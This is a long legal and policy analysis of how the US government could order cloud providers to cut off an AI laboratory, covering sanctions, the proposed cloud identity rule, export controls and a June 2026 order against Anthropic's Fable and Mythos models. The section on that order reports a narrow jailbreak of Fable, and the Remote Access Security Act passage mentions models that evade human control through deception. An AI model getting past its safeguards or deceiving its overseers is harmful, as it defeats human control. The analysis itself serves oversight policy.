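| Typical notice | None, unless OFAC issues a wind-down licence | Weeks or months |

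A ban on a service avoids the ownership question. A ban on AI computing for Sablemere's country would apply no matter which local company had signed the contract. But it would also apply to hospitals and universities there, and Sablemere would have time to take its weights home. A government worried about one laboratory would do better to block that laboratory. If it fears that the work will move to another firm in the same country, it can do both, blocking the laboratory first so that the files are frozen before the government announces the wider ban.

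The European Union has gone further than the United States in restricting compute. Its early bans resembled OFAC's. The eighth sanctions package, in October 2022, covered IT consultancy, and in December 2023 the EU removed an exemption for some software updates. In October 2025, the Council of the EU adopted the nineteenth package, which bans providing AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government and companies established in Russia. This is close to a compute cutoff for an entire country, although the EU imposed it because of the war in Ukraine, not because of any danger from Russian models.

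### What the Russian bans achieved

The large providers seem to have complied, and sometimes acted before they had to. Amazon stopped accepting new cloud customers from Russia and Belarus in March 2022, more than two years before OFAC's ban. Microsoft shut off its cloud services in Russia in March 2024 in response to the EU's rules, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity. Softline, a Russian IT firm, advised users of Microsoft, Google and Amazon to move their data to local servers. Much of the business covered by the American ban had probably gone by the time it took effect, so the ban's own effect is hard to measure.

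Russian firms kept using Western software anyway. The Institute cites a working group at Stanford University, which found in 2024 that such software still dominated the Russian energy industry. In May 2024 President Putin decreed that at least 80% of companies in key sectors must switch to Russian software by 2030, which suggests that most had not yet switched.

This persistence is weaker evidence about compute than it seems. Software installed on a company's own computers keeps working after its maker stops sending updates, but a customer can't use a rented chip once the provider closes the account. Russian law also required cloud providers to store data inside Russia, so many firms had little to lose in foreign data centres.

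Sberbank is a better test because it is both a blocked person and an AI developer. The United States fully blocked Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in April 2022, and a year later the bank launched GigaChat, a rival to ChatGPT. It already owned supercomputers, which the sanctions could not take away. Sablemere would be far more exposed because it rents its cluster.

### The exemption for information

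IEEPA does not let the President regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1988. Its purpose was to protect Americans' right to receive information from any country, according to *International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, an encyclopedia article. In 1994 Congress widened it to cover information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". A second exemption protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

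Courts applied these words to internet hosting in 2020. That August, President Trump issued orders under IEEPA against the Chinese video app TikTok and messaging app WeChat. The Commerce Department's rules would have removed both from app stores and forbidden American firms to host them. This would have cut a foreign customer off from every domestic provider at once, but judges blocked the rules before they took full effect.

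WeChat's users won first, in September, when Judge Laurel Beeler in California held that they had raised serious First Amendment questions because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. A week later, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington halted the removal of TikTok from app stores, finding that it probably violated both exemptions in IEEPA. In October, in a case brought by three TikTok creators, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania also suspended the ban on hosting TikTok. She reasoned that the videos were informational materials and that banning the services that carried them regulated them indirectly.

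These rulings were preliminary, and no appeals court settled the question before President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021. The rulings are still a serious obstacle to cutting off Sablemere's chatbot. Any Americans who use it to read and write could argue, as the TikTok creators did, that closing its servers stops information from crossing the border. The users could bring that case themselves, even if a court refused to hear one from a foreign laboratory.

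The exemption gives a training run much weaker protection. A laboratory that rents 20,000 chips for three months is buying the use of machines to make a model that does not exist yet. OFAC has long read the exemption narrowly, and its regulations do not exempt materials that were not fully created at the time of the transaction. In several programmes, they also do not exempt leased capacity on telecommunications networks, which is a fair analogy for leased chips. No court has ruled on rented AI chips, but the government would find the cutoff of training runs the easiest part of the order to defend.

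Finished weights are harder to classify. They are a file of numbers, so a laboratory could call them information and argue that sending them home is an exempt export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls Anthropic's Fable model and its outputs "arguably informational materials". A company made the same argument in a June 2026 lawsuit, after the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's models. The essay concludes that IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for that restriction. But it discusses users who send questions to a model, and renting the underlying chips is further from speech.

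An order could reduce the risk of a judge suspending all of it by treating the activities separately. It could end training at once, freeze the weights, and grant a short licence to keep the public chatbot running. A judge who objected to shutting down the chatbot would then have no reason to suspend the rest of the order. However, this might leave a dangerous model in use for longer.

IEEPA also applies only to property. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that OFAC could not block some of the code behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. The court reasoned that nobody owned this code because nobody could change, remove or control it. A cloud account clearly has an owner, but an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded may not. OFAC might therefore be unable to block the copies even if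 it listed the model's developer.

### What the tariff ruling changes

In February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources*, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had relied on the act's power to "regulate" imports. The Court held that this power does not include the power to tax, and noted that no president had read the act as granting a power to impose tariffs in nearly fifty years.

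The same reasoning supports ordinary sanctions. The provision has nine verbs, including "block", "regulate" and "prohibit". The majority described each as a distinct action a president might take in "sanctioning foreign actors" or controlling Americans who deal with them, and its examples included prohibiting transactions. Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* also reads "regulate" as still covering the controls typical of emergency sanctions. An order to stop renting chips to Sablemere prohibits a transaction and raises no money. The ruling would be a problem if the government let foreign laboratories keep renting chips in exchange for a surcharge, because the surcharge would look like a tax.

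The legal authority for a very broad cutoff is less certain. Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the government to have clear authority from Congress for a power of great economic and political importance. He refused to make an exception for emergencies. Mondaq's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* notes that challengers can now raise the doctrine against sanctions and export restrictions too. But only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of the opinion. Three other justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary, and the three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs.

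Blocking one laboratory would hardly count as a major question, since presidents have blocked foreign persons under IEEPA since the 1979 Iranian hostage crisis. A ban on renting AI chips to every foreign customer would be new and could cost American providers many billions of dollars. The government could point to the word "prohibit" in IEEPA, which is much clearer authority than it had for tariffs, and to OFAC's 2024 cloud ban. But that ban covers only two kinds of business software in one country, so it would offer the government little support.

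## Barring foreign customers under the proposed cloud rule

A sanctions listing can close a cloud account, but sanctions were not designed for cloud services. The US government has drafted one rule specifically to keep foreign customers off American clouds, which the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. Like most sanctions, the rule is based on IEEPA, and it would be subject to the same exemption for information. Unlike a sanctions listing, it would close accounts without freezing their contents. It still appears to be only a proposal.

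### From the 2021 order to the 2024 draft

The rule began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving on before investigators could get the records through legal process. Some rented through foreign resellers, which made them harder to trace. Trump (2021) signed *Executive Order 13984* on 19 January, the last full day of his first term. It directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify who their foreign customers were. The national security adviser, Robert O'Brien (2021), said the order closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

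The order relied on the national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama declared in 2015, so it dealt with hacking and did not mention AI. It gave the department 180 days to propose regulations, but the department took three years. The department asked for suggestions in September 2021 and received 21 comments. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI added that providers would have to make their foreign resellers check customers too, and would have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

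The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a proposed rule to carry out both orders. It would require identity checks and AI training reports, and would let the Secretary bar foreign customers through "special measures".

### Identity checks

Under the draft, every American IaaS provider would need a written programme for identifying customers. The provider would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, phone number, email address and source of payment, and the IP addresses they use to access the account. It would have to verify the customer's identity before opening the account. Providers could choose their own method, as long as it gave them a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Trump's order had also called for national identification numbers, but the department left them out as too burdensome.

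For a corporate customer, the provider would also have to identify any individual who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. This test is wider than OFAC's 50% rule. If Sablemere, the invented laboratory, owned 49% of a start-up and appointed most of its board, OFAC would not automatically block the start-up, but its cloud provider should at least learn who controls it.

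Customers would be exempt once the provider had established that they and their owners were American. The provider could not rely on a customer's claim to be American, so it would have to ask every customer questions.

Foreign resellers would need identification programmes. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix a faulty programme would have to end the relationship within 30 days. American resellers would count as providers and have the same duties as the firms that own the machines.

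Each provider would also send the department an annual filing with its number of customers, a list of its foreign resellers, and details of any foreign accounts it had not verified. These filings could be as useful in a cutoff as the checks themselves, because the government currently has no complete list of the firms it would have to give orders to. The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The low figure covers only direct providers, while the high one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country because the department did not know how many of them resold cloud services.

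A provider could avoid the identity checks by showing that it had a good programme for preventing abuse of its service. The Secretary could revoke that exemption at any time.

### Special measures

Special measures are the part of the Department of Commerce's (2024) proposed rule that would work as an ordered cutoff. The Secretary could forbid American providers to open or keep accounts for a named foreign person, or for all foreign persons in a named jurisdiction. The rule would require "reasonable grounds" for a finding about the person or jurisdiction.

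| | Named foreign person | Whole foreign jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Required finding | A pattern of obtaining American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of offering services that others use for it | A significant number of foreign persons who do either of these things |
| Factors to weigh | How far the person carries out or helps such activity; how much legitimate business its services support; whether milder action would be enough | Evidence that attackers obtained American cloud services there; how much malicious activity comes from there; whether the United States has a legal assistance treaty with it and how well cooperation works |
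| Who could lose accounts | That person, including through accounts that others hold on its behalf | Any foreign person located there |

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. In choosing a measure, the Secretary would weigh competitive harm to American providers, harm to legitimate business, and effects on areas such as national security, supply chains and public health. The Secretary would explain the decision in an unclassified written determination, and two congressional committees would receive notice within ten days.

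The Secretary could also impose conditions on an account instead of banning it. The draft does not define "conditions", so the department might be able to let a customer keep its stored files and ordinary servers while denying it access to AI chips. A provider that ignored a special measure would face the same penalties under IEEPA as one that breached sanctions.

Special measures would be a poor tool for an emergency because, under the draft, no provider would have to act until 180 days after the determination. The determination would lapse 365 days after the Secretary issued it unless the department published an extension, so a measure that was not renewed would bind providers for only about 185 days.

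If Sablemere had just started a three-month training run on rented chips, it could finish the run, start another and copy its weights home before any cloud provider had to close its account. OFAC, by contrast, can block a customer the day it publishes the customer's listing.

The delay may be a drafting mistake. Trump's order has a 180-day waiting period, but it starts when the department issues its final identity-check regulations and does not restart with each new target. The order also sets no time limit on special measures. In its introduction to the draft, the department instead has determinations taking effect 30 days after publication. The department could shorten the delay in a final rule without a change to the order.

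Both findings are about hacking, which is a more basic problem for AI safety. The draft defines malicious cyber-enabled activity as unauthorised activity meant to compromise computer systems or the information on them. Heim and colleagues pointed out that training a model that might later help hackers does not fit this definition. Even one attack by Sablemere might not be a "pattern". The jurisdiction measure would not require any finding about Sablemere, so if enough hackers in its country rented American servers, the Secretary could bar every customer there, including Sablemere. Barring a whole country's customers would be hard to defend as a measure against one laboratory.

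### The banking power behind the idea

The special measures in the proposed cloud rule closely resemble a power over foreign banks in section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Under that section, the Treasury can find that a foreign bank or jurisdiction is "of primary money laundering concern" and then choose among five special measures. Four require American banks to keep records or collect information. The fifth prohibits or restricts correspondent accounts, which foreign banks hold at American banks to make payments in dollars. The proposed rule borrows much of this language, and one of its headings refers to foreigners "of primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern".

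The Treasury can impose the fifth measure only by regulation, which normally means publishing a proposal and taking comments. Under the draft rule, Commerce would need only a determination, which would be simpler but would give the target no chance to respond before the Secretary decides.

A proposed cutoff can devastate a bank even before the rule is final. In September 2005 the Treasury proposed to cut off Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau that handled North Korean money. Customers withdrew about a third of its deposits within days, although the Treasury did not issue the final rule until March 2007. In February 2018 the Treasury proposed the same measure against ABLV, a large Latvian bank, and less than two weeks later the European Central Bank declared it failing or likely to fail.

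A public warning would probably do much less damage to an AI laboratory than to a bank. Depositors and other banks can abandon a bank in an afternoon, but for another 180 days Sablemere could keep using the chips it depends on. Some providers might drop Sablemere early to protect their reputations, as several firms did with Kiwi Farms, but the warning would mainly give the laboratory time to save its files. The success of section 311 against banks is therefore weak evidence that its cloud version would work.

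Reviews of section 311 also found problems in how the Treasury used it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in 2008 that the Treasury needed to coordinate better with other departments and needed better guidance for using the power. In 2015 a federal judge temporarily stopped the Treasury from cutting off FBME, a Tanzanian bank that operated mainly in Cyprus. The judge found that the Treasury had probably disclosed too little of its unclassified evidence and failed to consider conditions milder than a ban. The court upheld a revised rule in 2017, almost three years after the Treasury first proposed to cut off the bank.

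A cloud customer could make similar arguments. Under the draft, the Secretary must consider whether milder action would be enough, and a determination made without doing so would be easy to challenge in court.

### Reports on AI training

Providers would also have to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with hacking. The draft sets no compute threshold for this requirement. The department planned to publish technical conditions later to determine which models were covered, and these could include a threshold.

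A provider would have to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The report would give the customer's identity, the estimated number of computing operations, the expected start and end dates, and the kind of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected its model weights and list any security breaches in the previous four years that had exposed them. A foreign reseller would report to its American provider, which would pass the report on to the department.

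The reporting duty would also cover less obvious arrangements. In one of the department's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. If the American company has reason to believe the credits will pay for training a covered model, it would have to report the deal. In another, a training run looks too small to matter until new results suggest the model will be more capable than expected, and the provider would have to report it at that point.

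A report would not stop the training or let the department close the account. Officials could ask for more information, and the provider would have 15 days to answer. Even if they decided the model was dangerous, they would need evidence of hacking before they could use special measures. They could share the reports with OFAC or export control officials, so the reports might be most useful in support of other powers.

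### Objections and replies

Most commenters in 2021 expected the rule to be a burden, and many worried that it would be expensive. The department replied that providers could adapt the checks to their size and risks, use another provider's programme or apply for an exemption. It estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. That range is too wide to show whether the rule would be expensive, and it covers only administrative work such as writing programmes and checking customers.

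It therefore leaves out the loss that may matter most to providers. Some commenters warned that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds rather than risk a sudden ban, but the department did not estimate how many might leave. It replied that it had tried to minimise costs to American businesses, and the draft makes competitive harm a factor in choosing a special measure. That factor might restrain the Secretary in a particular case, but it would not reassure a customer who was already worried that the power exists.

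Commenters wanted the rule to be consistent with European and Californian data protection law. The department said it had tried to ensure that the information was either not protected by those laws or covered by an exception. The draft would also limit access to customer records within each provider. But providers would have to keep a foreign customer's records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used, so the rule would create a large store of personal data.

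Commenters generally supported checks on all prospective customers, not only foreign ones. The department limited verification to foreign customers because Trump's order dealt with foreign hackers. Some commenters doubted that checks would stop skilled hackers. Others argued that the rule should not apply to foreign subsidiaries of American providers, and the department agreed, so the rule would not cover some overseas data centres.

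Several commenters asked the Commerce Department to use existing powers, including OFAC's sanctions procedures. The department said it had drawn on those procedures, but this does not explain why it needs its own, slower power to act against a named customer. The better argument for special measures is that they can cover a whole jurisdiction, or attach conditions to an account, without freezing anyone's property.

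The 2024 draft drew further comments, and the department has not published a reply to them. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition, a trade group for hosting companies, asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. The request is partly reasonable, because a provider normally cannot see what a customer is training. But a customer with something to hide could sign a false certification, and the provider can at least see how many chips the customer is using and for how long.

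### Where the rule stands

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place. The repeal removed the instruction behind the AI training reports. The department could try to justify the reports under the 2021 order as a way of tracking hackers, but that order does not mention AI, so a new order would be safer. The checks by foreign resellers are more likely to survive, because the 2021 order also calls for verifying people who sublet cloud services. The repeal did not affect the basis for special measures.

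*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. No final rule is publicly known to have followed, so an official who wanted to bar Sablemere in December 2026 would have to use another power.

Even if the department issued final regulations on 1 January 2027, Trump's order would prevent it from imposing special measures until 30 June, unless the President changed the order.

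Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, is now pressing for mandatory checks. On 8 December 2026, its president, Brad Smith, renewed his call for the government to make cloud providers screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behaviour (The News International, *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers*, 2026). The checks would apply to providers that sell frontier-scale compute (Mills, *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges*, 2026). That is much narrower than the 2024 draft, which would cover even a free trial of a small server.

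Smith argued that screening would add protection against misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Microsoft's plan would also let the government halt or delay the release of a dangerous frontier model, but according to Mills, the plan exempts open-weight models. Screening at the cloud provider may be meant to cover part of that gap.

Microsoft also has a commercial reason to prefer a legal requirement. A provider that screens customers voluntarily may lose some to less demanding rivals, but a law would bind those rivals too. Small providers would probably find the checks harder to afford than Microsoft would.

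Smith wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*, but nothing in the plan is law yet. As reported, the plan would help the government identify who is renting frontier-scale compute and let it stop a model's release. It does not appear to let the government make every provider close a customer's account.

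## Ordering a cutoff through export controls

Unlike the proposed cloud rule, US export controls are already in force, and the Commerce Department can impose a new one on a single company overnight. It did so in June 2026, and Anthropic withdrew two AI models within hours. But export controls are much harder to use against a cloud account, because they apply to things that cross a border or are transferred to a foreigner, and a foreign customer who rents a chip in Virginia never receives the chip.

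### How the law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main US statute for controlling "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Unlike most sanctions, these controls do not require the President to declare an emergency first.

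The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. BIS can require a licence for:

- an export, which sends an item out of the United States;
- a reexport, which sends it from one foreign country to another;
- an in-country transfer, which passes it to someone else within a foreign country;
- a deemed export, which releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.

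Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The Entity List restricts buyers by naming foreign companies and other organisations. Anyone who wants to send them the items specified in their entry needs a licence, which BIS often refuses. A committee from several departments decides whom to add.

An Entity List entry restricts a cloud customer much less than a sanctions listing does. If BIS listed Sablemere, the invented laboratory, American firms could not ship it chips without a licence. They could still rent it servers and store its files, because neither service sends Sablemere a controlled item. As of July 2026, BIS had added no entities to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global (2026).

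In September 2025, BIS adopted an ownership rule like OFAC's, extending the restrictions to companies that listed entities own. It then suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

BIS can act much faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for a stated transaction. The requirement starts at once, and BIS neither publishes the letter nor invites comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a public rule. In August 2022, for example, BIS used one to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence, then published a general rule six weeks later.

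The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS can issue an "is informed" letter without their approval. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed this to a House committee in July 2026.

### Why BIS treats cloud computing as a service

BIS's regulations mostly control items, and BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service because a customer who rents chips receives only the results of the computing. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS took the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. Companies widely rely on these opinions, and BIS still has them on its website.

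BIS can reach remote users indirectly by attaching conditions to chip exports. Under a January 2026 rule, some applicants for chip licences must list the remote users in China, Russia and six other places, and the recipient must screen out unauthorised users. A November 2026 rule goes further by requiring licences for chips in data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These rules do little about a data centre in Virginia, because nobody exports its chips.

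### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was very good at finding flaws in software. The public could use Fable, which had safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had some of those safeguards removed and went to a smaller group. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government before release.

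At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company immediately needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the requirement applied "until further notice" and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

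Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, which is part of ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick did not identify any such user or explain what Anthropic would have to fix.

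*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a fuller public account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could jailbreak Fable, or get past its safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents compute to it. Sacks also said that the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Kessler later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

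Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the seriousness of the jailbreak. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases by leading developers. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

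More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Their support suggests Anthropic's view was reasonable, but they may not have seen the government's evidence.

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available. On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again, but not Fable. He withdrew the rest of the order on 30 June, 18 days after it began, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

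### Is using a model an export?

The order was lawful only if Anthropic was exporting something when a foreigner typed a question into Fable and read the answer.

The government had a good argument about the model weights, since giving a foreign employee access to them looks like an ordinary deemed export. But the weights stay on the servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights alone would not have affected the public.

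Rozenshtein suggests that the government could treat a model's answers as exports instead. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyberattack, and the user clearly receives those. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and never said which controlled items their answers would help anyone make. This theory fits a ban on dangerous answers better than a ban on a whole model, though the government could reply that if the safeguards don't work, blocking the model is the only sure way to block those answers.

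The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Enough access might therefore amount to a transfer of the model. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule even though programmers can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code. BIS also explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

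The order's geographical scope was another weakness. The military-intelligence provision covers a short list of countries, but Lutnick's order applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown found a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do, but no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it. The bill does not settle the question, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency may already have. Senator McCormick's office said only that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access, in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

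Overall, the government had the weaker case for cutting off ordinary users, though a judge might have hesitated to overrule it on national security.

Legion LegalTech sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order. The American start-up had built its litigation software on Fable and employed developers in Canada. It argued, among other things, that no existing export classification covered access to models in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. ECRA makes such cases difficult because it exempts BIS from the usual statute for reviewing agency decisions, so a challenger generally has to show that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

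Legion dropped the suit once access returned, so no court decided the question. One of its lawyers complained that an agency could "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A compute cutoff could likewise end before any judge ruled on it, even if it had halted a training run for weeks.

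### Lessons for a compute cutoff

Anthropic disagreed with the government's facts and its process but still obeyed the same evening. Cloud providers would probably do the same, because few firms will risk prosecution to test a doubtful legal theory. They might need longer, though, because a provider ordered to cut off Sablemere would first have to find all of Sablemere's accounts, while Anthropic only had to turn off two of its own products.

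Americans also lost access, although the order did not forbid them to use the models. Checking every user's nationality at login would not have kept out every foreign national. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that companies build models into their own tools, so a foreign employee of an American customer might be using Fable indirectly. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the models, and they may have included researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards.

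An order against all foreign nationals would be much harder for cloud providers to follow than it was for Anthropic. If they turned off every AI chip until they had checked their customers' nationalities, most of the American AI industry would stop. An order that named one customer would avoid most of these problems, because a provider could close that customer's accounts without knowing anyone else's nationality.

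The Commerce Department never published a standard for how capable a model or how serious a jailbreak must be before the government restricts access. The department reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. This doesn't prove that the government was punishing Anthropic, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to dispel.

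The lack of a standard also gives BIS leverage over other developers. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at [its] disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release.

The case offers almost no evidence about a developer that refuses to cooperate, because Anthropic switched off the models itself. No cloud provider is publicly known to have received a similar letter. Anthropic kept its rented chips, its weights and its other models throughout.

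### Sending the letter to every cloud provider

BIS could send an "is informed" letter to every American cloud provider on the same day. The regulations also let it notify companies through a published notice, which would help because BIS has no complete list of providers.

A letter that required a licence to rent Sablemere chips in Virginia would have a weaker legal basis than the one Lutnick sent Anthropic. That letter treated access to a model as an export of technology. Even if a court accepted that argument, it would not carry over easily to chips. The rule on releases applies to technology and source code, while a chip is hardware, and a customer who runs a training job on it learns almost nothing about how to make one.

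BIS would have a better case for requiring a licence before finished weights left the country, because a file would then cross the border. A licence requirement could keep Sablemere from moving the model to its home country, but it would not stop the training. BIS's older opinions also generally treat the customer, not the cloud provider, as the exporter of data on rented servers, so a letter to the provider might go to the wrong party.

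The regulations also control services directly, by requiring US persons to get a licence before giving certain kinds of "support" to foreign weapons programmes and military-intelligence agencies, even if they send no controlled item. BIS also restricts American support for advanced chipmaking in China, and it refined those limits in 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In May 2025 BIS warned that the support rule could apply to Americans who help Chinese companies train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

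If officials had evidence that Sablemere was training a model for Chinese military intelligence, BIS could tell every American provider that it needed a licence to serve Sablemere, and could probably defend the order in court. But the power is narrow and does not cover support for China's and Russia's civilian intelligence and security agencies. In August 2026 lawmakers from both parties urged the administration to ban that support as well, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026). A laboratory training a dangerous model for commercial reasons would be even further outside the rule.

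### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would fill much of this gap by adding remote access to the transactions that BIS can control under ECRA. BIS could then require a licence for renting a chip that never moves. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Four senators, two from each party, had introduced a narrower version in December 2025. The texts of the House bill and the Senate bill differ in ways that matter for a cutoff:

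| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including companies with a parent there |
| Where the user is | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States |
| Items | Anything under ECRA's jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of sensitive items |
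| Type of access | Any network connection | Only infrastructure as a service |
| Required finding | Use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" to either |
| Expiry | None | After 10 years |

The House version is broad enough that BIS might use it to restrict access to both rented chips and finished models such as Fable. The Senate version would cover rented chips but not ordinary use of a finished model. The House version also covers access that results from negligence, so a provider that checked its customers carelessly could face civil penalties, though the bill would not lower the standard of proof for a criminal case.

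The Senate version is closer to a safety law. Its examples of serious risk include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to build or that evades human control through deception. But the words "has demonstrated" could make the bill hard to apply early in a training run, when the model may not yet have done anything alarming. Neither bill would close an account by itself, since BIS would still have to impose a control.

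The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, which also has the Senate version. In June 2026 the House bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, filed it as an amendment to the annual defence policy bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). There is no public sign that either version had become law by early December 2026.

Two other House members introduced a weaker bill on 26 June, while the order against Anthropic was still partly in force. IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that their Cloud Security Act would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, complained that China could dodge export controls by "simply renting what they can't buy".

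## Cutting off a domestic customer

Sanctions, the proposed cloud rule and export controls all apply only when a foreign party is involved. There may be none when an American company trains a model on chips it rents in Virginia. No federal statute plainly lets an official order every cloud provider to drop such a company. The company also has constitutional rights that a foreign laboratory with no presence in the United States mostly lacks.

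Tarnbrook is a hypothetical laboratory with American owners, staff and servers. Government lawyers could try to stretch several existing laws to cover it, but a law would achieve a full cutoff only if it could make every provider refuse Tarnbrook.

### The rights in the way

The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), which concerned a state law that let officials post the name of an excessive drinker and forbid anyone to sell that person liquor. The Court held that the state could not do this to a woman without giving her notice and a chance to object. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on the case in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), when she ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon.

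The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to hear objections before it acts, and allows a later hearing only in real emergencies. Lin's order gives the example of a suspected terrorist group that might move its money if warned. Model weights are at least as easy to move as money, so the government could reasonably argue for freezing Tarnbrook's stored files first and hearing the company's objections later. It would have a weaker argument for stopping a training run with two months to go, unless the run itself was dangerous.

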